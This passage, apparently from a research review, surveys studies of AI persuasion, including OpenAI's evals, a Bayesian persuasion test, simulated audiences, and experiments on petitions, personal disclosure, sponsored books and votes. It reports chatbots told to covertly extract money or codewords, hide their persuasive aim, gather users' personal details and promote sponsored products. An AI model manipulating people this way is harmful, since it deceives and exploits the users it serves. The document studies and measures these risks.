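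OpenAI recorded how often the mark paid and what share of the available money it handed over. The finished o1 received a payment in 27% of conversations but only 4% of the money, averaging about $15 per payment. The two measures can rank different models first. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4.5 received payments most often, in 57% of conversations, partly because it asked for as little as $2 or $3. Deep research, OpenAI's system for writing long research reports, took the largest share of the money, at 21%.

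In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without arousing suspicion. At the end, the second model learns about the game and tries to guess the word. The first model wins only if the second said the word and then fails to guess it. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games, while deep research won 24%, fewer than GPT-4o.

Deep research was the best at extracting money and one of the worst at eliciting a codeword. The games do not seem to measure a single persuasive ability, and a model can win either one without changing anyone's opinion.

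A third test used human judges and posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. OpenAI had its models write replies to the posts and compared these with human replies that had been persuasive. Other people rated each reply for persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

OpenAI then calculated how often a randomly chosen AI reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile. GPT-4o and the o1 models scored between 80 and 90, below the 95 that OpenAI would have considered clearly superhuman. But the raters judged how persuasive a text seemed. They did not hold the opinion being challenged, and OpenAI did not measure whether they changed their minds.

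### How OpenAI treats persuasion now

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Each risk had a scale from "low" to "critical", and both o1 and GPT-4.5 scored "medium" for persuasion.

When OpenAI published GPT-4.5's score, it announced that it was reconsidering its approach. It argued that real influence also depends on factors beyond persuasive writing, such as how people personalise and distribute the content and how often others see it. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework. The revised version covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria.

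In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced the change and said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

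OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a weaker form. In May 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". It also argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

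The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is consistent with this. The subjects of its seven main points include cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring, but not persuasion tests. The card does report a related test of how the model handles emotional reliance in users under 18.

OpenAI is right that we can learn little from either game about influence campaigns, which depend on reach and repetition. This is a good reason to add monitoring but a weaker reason to stop testing. Monitoring can detect a persuasive model only once people are using it, and only where the company can see the conversations. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot see how others use it, so testing before release matters more for such models.

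### Environments built on Bayesian persuasion

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tried to give automated tests a firmer theoretical basis by building theirs on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. The theory describes how a sender can influence a rational receiver purely by choosing what information to reveal. The sender commits in advance to a rule for doing this, and the receiver knows the rule.

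Suppose that a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 20 are sound and 80 are faulty. A buyer can't tell them apart and will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The dealer has three options:

- With no inspection, every car is 20% likely to be sound, and the buyer buys none.
- With a perfect inspection, the buyer buys the 20 sound cars.
- With a lax inspection that passes every sound car and a quarter of the faulty ones, 40 cars pass. Half of these are sound, so each is exactly 50% likely to be sound, and the buyer buys all 40.

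The dealer has doubled sales without lying. The buyer knows exactly how lax the inspection is, and buying is still a reasonable choice. If the inspection were any laxer, a car that passed would have less than a 50% chance of being sound, and the buyer would stop buying.

In the notation of the theory, μ is the buyer's belief that a car is sound, and μ₀ is the belief before any inspection, here 0.2. The function v̂(μ) is the dealer's payoff when the buyer holds belief μ, which is 1 for a sale (when μ is at least 0.5) and 0 otherwise. The dealer chooses an inspection to

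maximise E[v̂(μ)], subject to E[μ] = μ₀

where E means the average over all possible inspection results. The constraint means that good news in some cases has to be balanced by bad news in others. The lax inspection produces a belief of 0.5 for 40% of the cars and 0 for 60%, which averages 0.2 as required. The dealer's average payoff is 0.4.

Cheng and You built a test of persuasion in which language models play both sender and receiver. They took claims from four collections of human arguments, including ChangeMyView. The receiver rated its position on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", before and after hearing from the sender. The score was the average movement towards the sender's side.

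Larger models generally scored higher. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver and three rounds of messages, the model DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04, GPT-4o 0.62 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 0.23. But the choice of receiver mattered at least as much. These are DeepSeek-R1's gains against three receivers:

| Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
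| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Mistral-7B moved more than six times as far as Llama-3.1-8B after a single message from the same sender. Even a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 1.21 points against Mistral-7B, about five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama-3.1-8B. Scores from different receivers therefore cannot be compared. OpenAI avoids this problem by using GPT-4o as the target in every game, but its ranking may partly reflect GPT-4o's weaknesses.

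The receivers also differ from the rational buyer in the theory. The constraint on average beliefs limits how far a sender can move a rational receiver, but a language model need not satisfy it. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models make incoherent judgments. They asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and the reviews supported the view that the receiver had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The reviewers were not being persuaded themselves, so this is evidence only that the reactions look plausible to an observer.

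### What a simulated audience can stand in for

A direct way to check simulated audiences is to give them the same arguments as real ones. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, did this with 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's view. Eight language models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

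The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, when tossing a coin would have been wrong 50% of the time. The researchers report this as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the original posters 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.178, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079.

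The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. The reported error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, while the true figure was 50%. When the researchers asked the models to act as outside observers and predict the poster's reaction, all of them became more resistant. A score from a simulated audience therefore depends on the audience's prompt as well as the persuader's.

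These results are slightly better for simulation than they look. It is very difficult to guess whether one reply changed a stranger's mind, and another human might not do much better. A simulated audience only needs to be right on average to rank persuaders, and random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of conversations.

However, systematic errors would not cancel out, and Chen, Chen and Li found several. People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But when a reply used different vocabulary from the original post, a sign that it brought in new material, people were more likely to change their minds and the models were less likely to. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulated audience with these biases would underrate a persuader who brings new ideas or appeals to emotion.

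Using several models as the audience may not help much, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Cheng and You trained a small sender against one receiver and found that it also became more persuasive to two others, which they took as evidence that it had not merely learned to exploit the first. But it may have learned to exploit something that language models share and people do not.

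Some researchers instead check whether a simulation reproduces a known human pattern. People tend to be easier to persuade when the persuader resembles them, and *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) tested whether the same is true of models playing characters. Persuasion was weakest between characters with nothing in common. This check is weak because a model could have learned the pattern from descriptions in its training text, and because reproducing the direction of an effect does not show that its size is right.

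Better simulated persuadees may be possible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives the simulated person an explicit set of beliefs instead of leaving the person's reactions to a language model. At each turn, the program breaks the persuader's message into claims, updates the beliefs by the rules of probability, and writes a reply that expresses the new beliefs. Researchers can see which claim changed a belief, though the changes will be realistic only if the starting beliefs and the links between them are realistic.

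The most encouraging case is the reward model in the *Levers* study, which was in effect a simulated audience because it predicted how a person would react to each draft reply. It was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, and people changed their minds more when it chose the replies. But it worked much better with open models than with commercial ones, where it made no difference in one of the two experiments.

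Simulated audiences are most useful for studying the persuader's behaviour, such as whether it refuses, lies or makes threats, because researchers can judge this from a transcript even if the listener is unrealistic. Researchers can also use them to narrow a long list of prompts before testing the best few on people. Estimating how far a system would move human opinion, or which of two companies' models would move it further, still requires human participants. To show that a simulation could replace them, researchers would have to rank the same systems with both kinds of audience and get the same order.

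## Changing opinions and getting people to act

Most of the experiments described so far measured attitudinal outcomes, or stated opinions, but campaigns often want behavioural outcomes, such as signatures or donations. Opinion ratings are easy to collect and sensitive to small changes, so researchers would like to use them to predict action. That works only if the chatbots and prompts that change opinions most also get the most people to act.

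*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Talking with an AI made people much more likely to sign a petition, but its effect on their opinions poorly predicted how many would sign.

### The petition experiments

The researchers ran one experiment in September 2025, with 8,000 participants, and another in March 2026, with 9,950. Some people took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions from British campaigning organisations, and six petitions appeared in both. The causes included proportional representation, child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs.

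Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards, everyone repeated the ratings and had the chance to sign the petition.

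To sign the petition, participants had to say that they wanted to, open the form, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The signatures went to the real petition.

The experiments also measured what people did with money. In 2025, participants could donate part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4. They could also click a button up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3 pence per click, and later decide whether to switch the money raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In 2026, they directed 25 pence to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither. The table shows the difference between people who met the persuasive AI and the control group.

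| Action | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Chose the organisation over another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money | +2.3 | not measured |

The effects on signing and on the choice of charity are large, while those on giving and effort are small. The extra donations averaged 8 pence per person, and 2.3 clicks are worth about 7 pence. The clicking result also depended partly on the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it. Signing a petition takes a minute and leads to some unwanted email, so these experiments provide little evidence about more demanding actions.

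Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that the effects in their own study were similar to, and in many cases larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments varied widely.

The researchers designed most of the 2026 prompts specifically to produce action, but this probably explains only part of the increase from 12.8 to 19.7 points. The information prompt from the *Levers* study appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing still rose from about 12 points to 16.2. The newer models or the different mix of petitions may therefore account for much of the increase.

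People in the control group did not discuss the petition at all, so the measured effect includes any effect they would have seen from reading a leaflet about it, or from talking to a chatbot that briefly described it and asked for a signature. Every persuasive prompt began with the same instruction to get the person to sign, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from that instruction.

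### Signing rose more than support

In the 2026 experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. To compare this with the effect on signing, we need to know what share of the control group signed. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), describing the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), reports that about 21% signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% signed after it. This gap matches the effect on signing in the 2026 experiment.

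These shares imply an odds ratio of about 2.5. Under the conversion formula given earlier, the standardised effect is 0.55 × ln(2.5), or about 0.5, which is more than three times the effect on support.

The rise in support seems to explain only about a quarter of the extra signatures. Suppose people sign whenever their support for a petition passes some threshold, and 21% start above it. If everyone's support rises by 0.15 standard deviations, about 26% will be above it, which accounts for 5 of the roughly 20 extra signatures per 100 people. This estimate is crude, because people don't follow a single threshold and a seven-point scale misses small changes. But it suggests that most of the extra signatures came from people who acted on an opinion they already held, or who signed for reasons the rating didn't capture.

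### Whether opinion effects predict signing

Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of the persuasive AI to see whether effects on opinion predict effects on signing. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions, or conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt. The 2026 experiment had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. For each condition, the researchers calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it, then measured the correlation between the two across conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that opinion effects predicted signing effects perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not predict them at all.

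The correlation was 0.05 in 2025 and 0.18 in 2026, and neither differed significantly from zero. The 2025 analysis was exploratory, but the researchers preregistered the 2026 one.

These correlations measure whether prompts that raise average support more also produce more signatures. They compare conditions rather than individuals, so people who strongly support a petition may still be much more likely to sign it than people who oppose it.

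The 2025 correlation is based on only 15 data points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55. The 2026 correlation is based on only eight, and its interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79. With eight conditions, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the 2026 experiment could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship. If both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation, combining them gives about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51.

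Chance error in the measured effects makes the problem worse, because it pulls a correlation towards zero. Each condition in 2025 had only about 430 people, so each signing rate had a standard error of more than 2 percentage points. If the 15 conditions were really within a point or two of one another, no measure could have predicted their order.

The problem was less severe in 2026, when each condition had about 1,000 people. The researchers' test for differences among the eight strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 expected by chance. This implies that roughly 70% of the variation in signing effects was real rather than noise. If opinion effects had predicted signing perfectly, the measured correlation would have been around √0.7, or 0.84. It was 0.18, so a perfect relationship is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

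"Uncorrelated" is therefore too strong a conclusion. The data are compatible with opinion scores being a somewhat useful, somewhat misleading or irrelevant guide to signing effects. Even a correlation of 0.51, the top of the combined interval, would mean that opinion effects accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in signing effects. That is too little to choose reliably between two prompts, so it is better to count actions directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with donations when they compared AI with professional canvassers.

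### Facts changed opinions more than actions

The information prompt gives clearer evidence than the correlations, because it changed opinions more than other prompts did but was no better at getting people to act. In the 2025 petition experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of 200 randomly generated prompts. It had also been good at changing opinions in the *Levers* study. Its effect on signing the petition was about 12 points, compared with 13 for the mixture.

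In 2026, the researchers tested it against seven other strategies taken from research on what moves people to act. It was again among the best at changing opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures. This table shows the three most effective strategies for signing and the least effective:

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +23.7 pp |
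| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | Supply facts, evidence and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. These strategies were telling vivid stories to arouse empathy and outrage, encouraging people to see themselves as people who act on their values, asking them to imagine how they would regret doing nothing, and giving evidence that individual actions make a difference.

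Facts still increased signing by 16 points, which is large by the standards of this research. The strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than on opinion. The most effective strategy for signing had about one and a half times the effect of the least effective. For support, the effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not statistically significant. A campaign that wanted signatures would therefore gain something from a better prompt, but probably more from having the chatbot talk with more people.

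The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned from the conversation. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026. The correlations with effects on signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The result for support shows that 15 or even eight conditions are enough to detect a very close relationship. It doesn't prove that learning changed people's minds, because someone who has come to support a cause may remember the conversation as more informative.

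### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. For example, a canvasser persuades by talking an opponent of a policy into supporting it, and mobilises by reminding a supporter to vote.

This distinction may explain why the AI's effects on opinion differed from its effects on action. Hackenburg and colleagues split participants into those who already supported the petition (a rating above 5 out of 7) and everyone else. The AI affected opinion mostly among people who were not yet supporters and action mostly among those who were.

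An invented example shows how this could produce a correlation near zero. Suppose half of a group of 100 people support a petition, and 20 of the 100 would sign it without talking to a chatbot. One chatbot supplies facts and raises the other half's ratings by a full point, but persuades only three of them to sign. Another gives no arguments and helps supporters make a plan to sign, which changes nobody's rating but adds 15 signatures. The first chatbot would rank higher than the second in a study of opinions but lower in a study of signatures.

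The researchers checked whether a ceiling effect could explain this pattern and concluded that it did not. But they did not plan the analysis of supporters in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall effects on signing.

If the pattern holds, studies of opinion can miss AI's effect on what people do. A chatbot that got millions of sympathetic people to sign, donate or turn up might barely change their agreement on a 0–100 scale, particularly in studies that choose issues or participants so that opinions have room to move.

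AI can also change beliefs in both directions while changing behavior mainly in one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage to arguing against the theory. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, only the conversations that argued against the theory made much difference to what they wrote.

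One possible reason is that the debunking conversations produced more large changes of mind. If people change what they write only after a large change of mind, two persuaders with the same average effect on belief can have very different effects on behaviour. The posts were only an exercise, so they are weaker evidence about action than a real signature would be.

### The persuasion rate

A rise of 19.7 points in signing is hard to compare with results from other campaigns, because studies differ in how many people would have acted anyway and how many receive the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence on advertising, voting and fundraising, adjust for both with a measure called the persuasion rate. It estimates the share of people who act because of a message, among those who receive it and would not otherwise have acted:

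`f = 100 × (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]`

Here `yT` and `yC` are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, `eT` and `eC` are the shares who receive the message, and `y0` is the share who would act without any message.

The formula comes from counting the people who act in each group. A share `y0` would act even without the message. The others who act received the message, would not have acted without it, and were persuaded by it. With the persuasion rate written as a fraction, their share is `e × f × (1 − y0)`. Subtracting the control group's total from the treatment group's removes the people who would act anyway, and rearranging the result gives the formula.

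DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The mailing persuaded half of the 2% of the group who received it and would not otherwise have voted.

In the petition experiment, everyone in the treatment group talked with the persuasive AI and nobody in the control group did, so `eT` is 1 and `eC` is 0. In the control group, 21% signed, so the persuasion rate is 0.197 / 0.79, or about 25%. Out of every 100 people, 21 would have signed anyway, and about 20 of the other 79 signed because of the conversation. The same calculation gives about 30% for the combined strategy and 21% for information about the issue.

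For comparison, door-to-door canvassing in a 1998 election in New Haven raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. The AI's raw effect of 19.7 points was eight times as large, but canvassers reached only 27% of the households they were meant to visit. Their persuasion rate was about 16%, and the AI's was only about one and a half times that. Even this comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because going out to vote takes more effort than filling in a form on a screen that is already open.

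The formula can mislead when only some people receive a message. The paper *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that it often overstates the true rate. Suppose canvassers reach 20 people out of 100, and 50 of the 100 would vote anyway. If the canvassers mostly find non-voters at home, 16 of the 20 might not otherwise vote. If four of these 16 then decide to vote, the true rate is 25%. The formula gives 0.04 / (0.2 × 0.5), or 40%, because it uses the share of non-voters among all 100 people, which is 50%, instead of the share among the 20 reached, which is 80%.

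This problem does not affect the petition experiment, where the whole treatment group had the conversation. The rate there may be slightly too low, because it counts only the net gain in signatures. If, of every 100 participants, the AI put off 2 who would otherwise have signed, it must have persuaded nearly 22 others to sign, and the true rate would be about 27%.

A high persuasion rate matters less if few people receive the message. The researchers paid participants to talk with the AI, but a campaign would have to find willing listeners. If 5% of the people a campaign approached agreed to talk and responded as the participants did, signing would rise by 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.79, or about 1 percentage point, among everyone approached.

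## Disclosure, purchases and votes as persuasion goals

The size of a persuasive effect depends on what the persuader wants people to do or believe. A chatbot that easily gets people to mention their age may have little effect on how they vote. Besides studying opinions and petition signing, researchers have tested whether AI can get people to reveal personal information, choose a product, prefer a candidate, or accept or reject a conspiracy theory.

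### What makes a goal hard

Six features of a goal seem to matter most.

Persuasion goals differ in what the persuadee has to give up, such as money, time, privacy or reputation. In the petition experiments, for example, the AI increased signing much more than it increased donations.

The starting position is how close a person already is to doing what the persuader wants. An undecided person may need little persuading, while a committed supporter cannot be persuaded any further.

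Habits can make people easier or harder to persuade. It is easy to get people to do something they do every day, such as clicking a link, but hard to get a lifelong supporter of one party to vote for another.

People may also agree more readily to something they can undo, because a mistake would do them less harm. This applies only if they consider whether they can undo it.

People become guarded when they recognise a request as persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of academic economists. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased.

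Finally, a delay between the conversation and the act gives people time to forget the arguments or hear the other side.

None of the experiments below varied all six features separately. The features help explain why results differ between goals, but we don't know how much each one contributes.

### Revealing personal information

Telling a chatbot your age or job has no downside at the time, and many people already do it. Disclosure is also immediate, and it is the hardest of these goals to undo, because you can't make a stranger forget what you told them.

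Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots about any topic they liked. Each chatbot combined one of three open models with one of four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot. The other three told the chatbot to collect personal information by asking directly, by helping with the person's request before asking, or by doing that and also being sympathetic. Participants learned the study's purpose afterwards and could withdraw their data.

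A language model then counted the personal details in each conversation. People revealed almost nothing to the ordinary chatbot and significantly more to the other three. They most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions or income less often.

The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details, so much of this effect may come just from asking. The other three asked about equally often, so the differences among them are more informative. The direct and helpful chatbots collected similar amounts, and the sympathetic one collected less.

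However, the sympathetic chatbot got more truthful answers. Zhan and colleagues compared what some participants told the chatbots with the details that Prolific held about them, and confirmed 40 cases of false information, 33 from the direct and helpful chatbots and only 4 from the sympathetic one. Participants also saw the sympathetic chatbot as less of a privacy risk, while many of those who used the direct one complained about its questions. When people recognised that a chatbot was trying to get information out of them, they often still answered but gave false information.

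Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the clear winner. That judgment is reasonable if the aim is to collect accurate information, but the approach would rank last of the three by number of details collected.

The researchers also gave 50 other people an optional form, which promised a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it, while 93% and 97.5% revealed something to the two most successful versions of the chatbot. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers recruited the form group separately and compared it with the versions that had done best. Participants in both groups may also have revealed more than usual because they trusted a university study.

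### Choosing a product

Steering a shopper from one product to another is a relatively easy persuasion goal, because the shopper has already decided to choose something, often has no firm opinion about the alternatives, and chooses on the spot.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book for free. Software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

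The last column of this table shows how well participants could tell which books the system had promoted. It gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
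| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. By the formula in the previous section, it persuaded about 47% of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. The five models tested, each from a different company, had similar effects.

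When Salvi and colleagues told the models to conceal their intent, fewer people noticed the attempt to persuade them, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. The models had become less one-sided, writing more about the other books and giving fewer warnings about them.

These warnings may have mattered more than praise. The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, so praise could not explain why only some conversations succeeded. People chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot had raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the pattern doesn't prove the tactics caused the choices. The chatbots rarely fabricated information outright.

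The labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that labels don't work, because the standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, before any correction for multiple tests, and because the researchers ran the labelled and unlabelled versions in separate studies about two weeks apart. It seems clear that labels are not enough, since more than half of the people who saw them still picked a sponsored book.

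To find out whether people valued the book they had picked, the researchers let them keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It does suggest that people who picked promoted books liked them about as much as others liked theirs. But in every group most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost at least $2.99, so few can have cared much about their choice. The experiment did not test whether people could be persuaded to spend their own money on a product they had not planned to buy, which would be a harder goal.

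The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. People may therefore resent commercial persuasion once they recognise it, but here they learned of it only after they had chosen a book.

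### Links, code and small sums of money

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested earlier models on other small requests. The models talked with people and tried to get them to click a link, look something up, run code or give up money. These tests are now mainly of historical interest because much more capable models have replaced those tested.

The requests differ in how much harm they can do and how obvious that harm is. Looking something up takes effort but is usually harmless. People may click a link out of habit, before considering whether it is safe. Running unfamiliar code can give a stranger control of a computer, but only someone who knows this will see the risk. Giving up money is an obvious loss, although losing part of a study bonus may hurt less than losing one's own savings.

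People in a study may also assume that the researchers would not let a link or program harm them. If so, the tests would overestimate how readily people comply with a stranger. The tests might also underestimate the danger, because a real fraudster can choose whom to approach and what to ask for, while the researchers decided both in advance.

### Preferring a candidate and casting a vote

Winning a vote is harder because many people have a settled preference and have voted the same way for years. They are also used to political persuasion, and the election may be weeks away.

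*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion around three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Similar experiments in 2025 included 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

These experiments had no neutral control group, so each effect is the difference between people who talked to an AI arguing for one candidate and people who talked to an AI arguing for the other. If each AI moves its group 5 points toward its candidate, the difference is 10 points.

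The table shows the gap in preference between the two candidates on a 0–100 scale, and the gap in the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate if the election were held that day. The Polish votes are for the first round.

| Country | Preference | Stated vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
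| Poland | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in The Star's news report *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote. This is close to many of the gaps in the table, but each gap combines the effects of two opposing AIs. During the conversation, the pro-Carney AI raised Carney's share by 5.0 points, and the pro-Poilievre AI raised Poilievre's by 7.2. A campaign would have only one of these AIs, so these smaller figures are a better guide to what it could gain.

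As in the *Levers* study, facts seemed to help the AI persuade. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, more than half the original effect in each country.

The AI's effect also depended on people's starting preferences. In the United States, talking with an AI that shared a person's preference did little to change that preference, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reported that likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris AI moved 3.9 points towards Harris.

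The largest effects came from a smaller experiment with 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without an extreme opinion, support was 22.7 points higher for those who talked with an AI arguing for the measure than for those who talked with one arguing against it. This experiment did include a control AI for people with extreme opinions. Compared with the control, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. A strong opinion about an unfamiliar proposal may be easier to change than a preference between two famous politicians, although the experiment included only 99 strong opponents.

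How well people could recognise the persuasion is harder to judge. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told US participants that the AI was neutral and that the study's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Some participants probably realised that the AI was trying to persuade them, but a campaign's chatbot that openly declared its side might have less effect.

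### From a stated preference to a vote

A preference for a candidate affects an election only if the person votes for that candidate. Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. In the United States, each candidate's AI raised this rating by about 2 points on a 0–100 scale among that candidate's supporters, compared with fellow supporters who talked to the opposing AI. The median rating among Trump supporters was already 100, which left little room for an increase.

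The US chatbots also had instructions to make the other side's supporters less likely to vote, according to 404 Media. They did not significantly reduce that likelihood. In Canada, neither AI clearly raised intention to vote among its candidate's supporters, and in Poland only the one arguing for Trzaskowski did.

All of these are answers to survey questions. Asking how someone would vote "today" removes the delay before a real election. For the US participants, that delay was about two months, during which they could hear from both campaigns many times. Because ballots are secret, researchers also can't check whom a participant voted for, though in some places they can check whether the person voted.

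When the researchers contacted the US participants again more than a month later, the effects were weaker but still evident, according to Science News. To estimate how much had lasted, Lin and colleagues tested whether the people whose ratings changed most during the conversation were still furthest from their original ratings. They used this method because it detects small lasting effects better than comparing the two groups again.

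The method can count an error in the first rating as lasting persuasion. Suppose someone whose settled opinion is 45 carelessly answers 40 the first time, then answers 45 both after the conversation and a month later. The method would count this as a lasting change of 5 points, although the AI changed nothing. Adjusting for the first rating does not remove the problem, because that rating contains the error. The researchers checked their method with simulations, but the simulated first ratings contained no error. Comparing the groups again would be less sensitive but would keep the protection of random assignment.

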